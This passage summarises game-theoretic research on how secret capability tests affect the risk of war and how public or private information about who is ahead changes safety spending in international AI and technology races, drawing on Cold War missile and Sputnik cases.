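As the test becomes more expensive, B uses it less often, but A also lowers its offer, which makes B more likely to refuse if it has tested itself. The lower offer has the larger effect, so war is most likely when the test is moderately expensive. Once the test costs more than 3.75, B stops using it and the risk of war disappears.

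The table describes a case where the uncertainty is fairly small compared with the costs of war. If B's value of war could vary by more than 40 points (twice the combined costs), A would offer less to a B that had tested itself than to one that had not. A secret test can then prevent a war, because B may learn it is weaker than it thought and accept an offer it would otherwise have refused. The risk is still highest when costs are moderate.

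The danger in this model arises because the test is secret. If A saw the result too, it could offer exactly what war was worth to B, and they would settle. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev that fits this. In the fifteenth century, uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict, and later demonstrations reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs together. But those demonstrations took place on the battlefield, so they are weak evidence that peaceful ones would have had the same effect.

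### What rivals do when they learn who is ahead

Information about AI can also be dangerous when no war is expected. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each chooses how much performance to sacrifice for safety. If they learn that they are close, both cut back on safety to win, whereas learning that one is far ahead leads them to compete less and lets them be more careful.

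The effect is easiest to calculate when even the smallest lead in performance is sure to win. Let *η* be how much a state minds losing to its rival, from just above 0 to 1, and Δ the gap in capability between the two. If both states know the gap, the leader wins and the probability of a disaster is

1 − Δ/*η*,

or zero if Δ is larger than *η*. With *η* at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race safe, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90 percent chance.

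Public information about capabilities is safer than private information when small leads matter less. In one example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer if a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state less than about a 65 percent chance of winning, and more dangerous if the chance is higher. The safest case, or at least one no worse than private information, is when states don't know even their own capabilities.

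Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave accurate, public evidence that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases make both effects plausible, but the way they were chosen makes them a weak test of the model.

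Published tests showing that two states' AI was almost equally good might therefore speed up the race. Tests showing a wide gap might slow it, but the model leaves out war, and a state that learned it was far behind might attack before its rival's lead became decisive.
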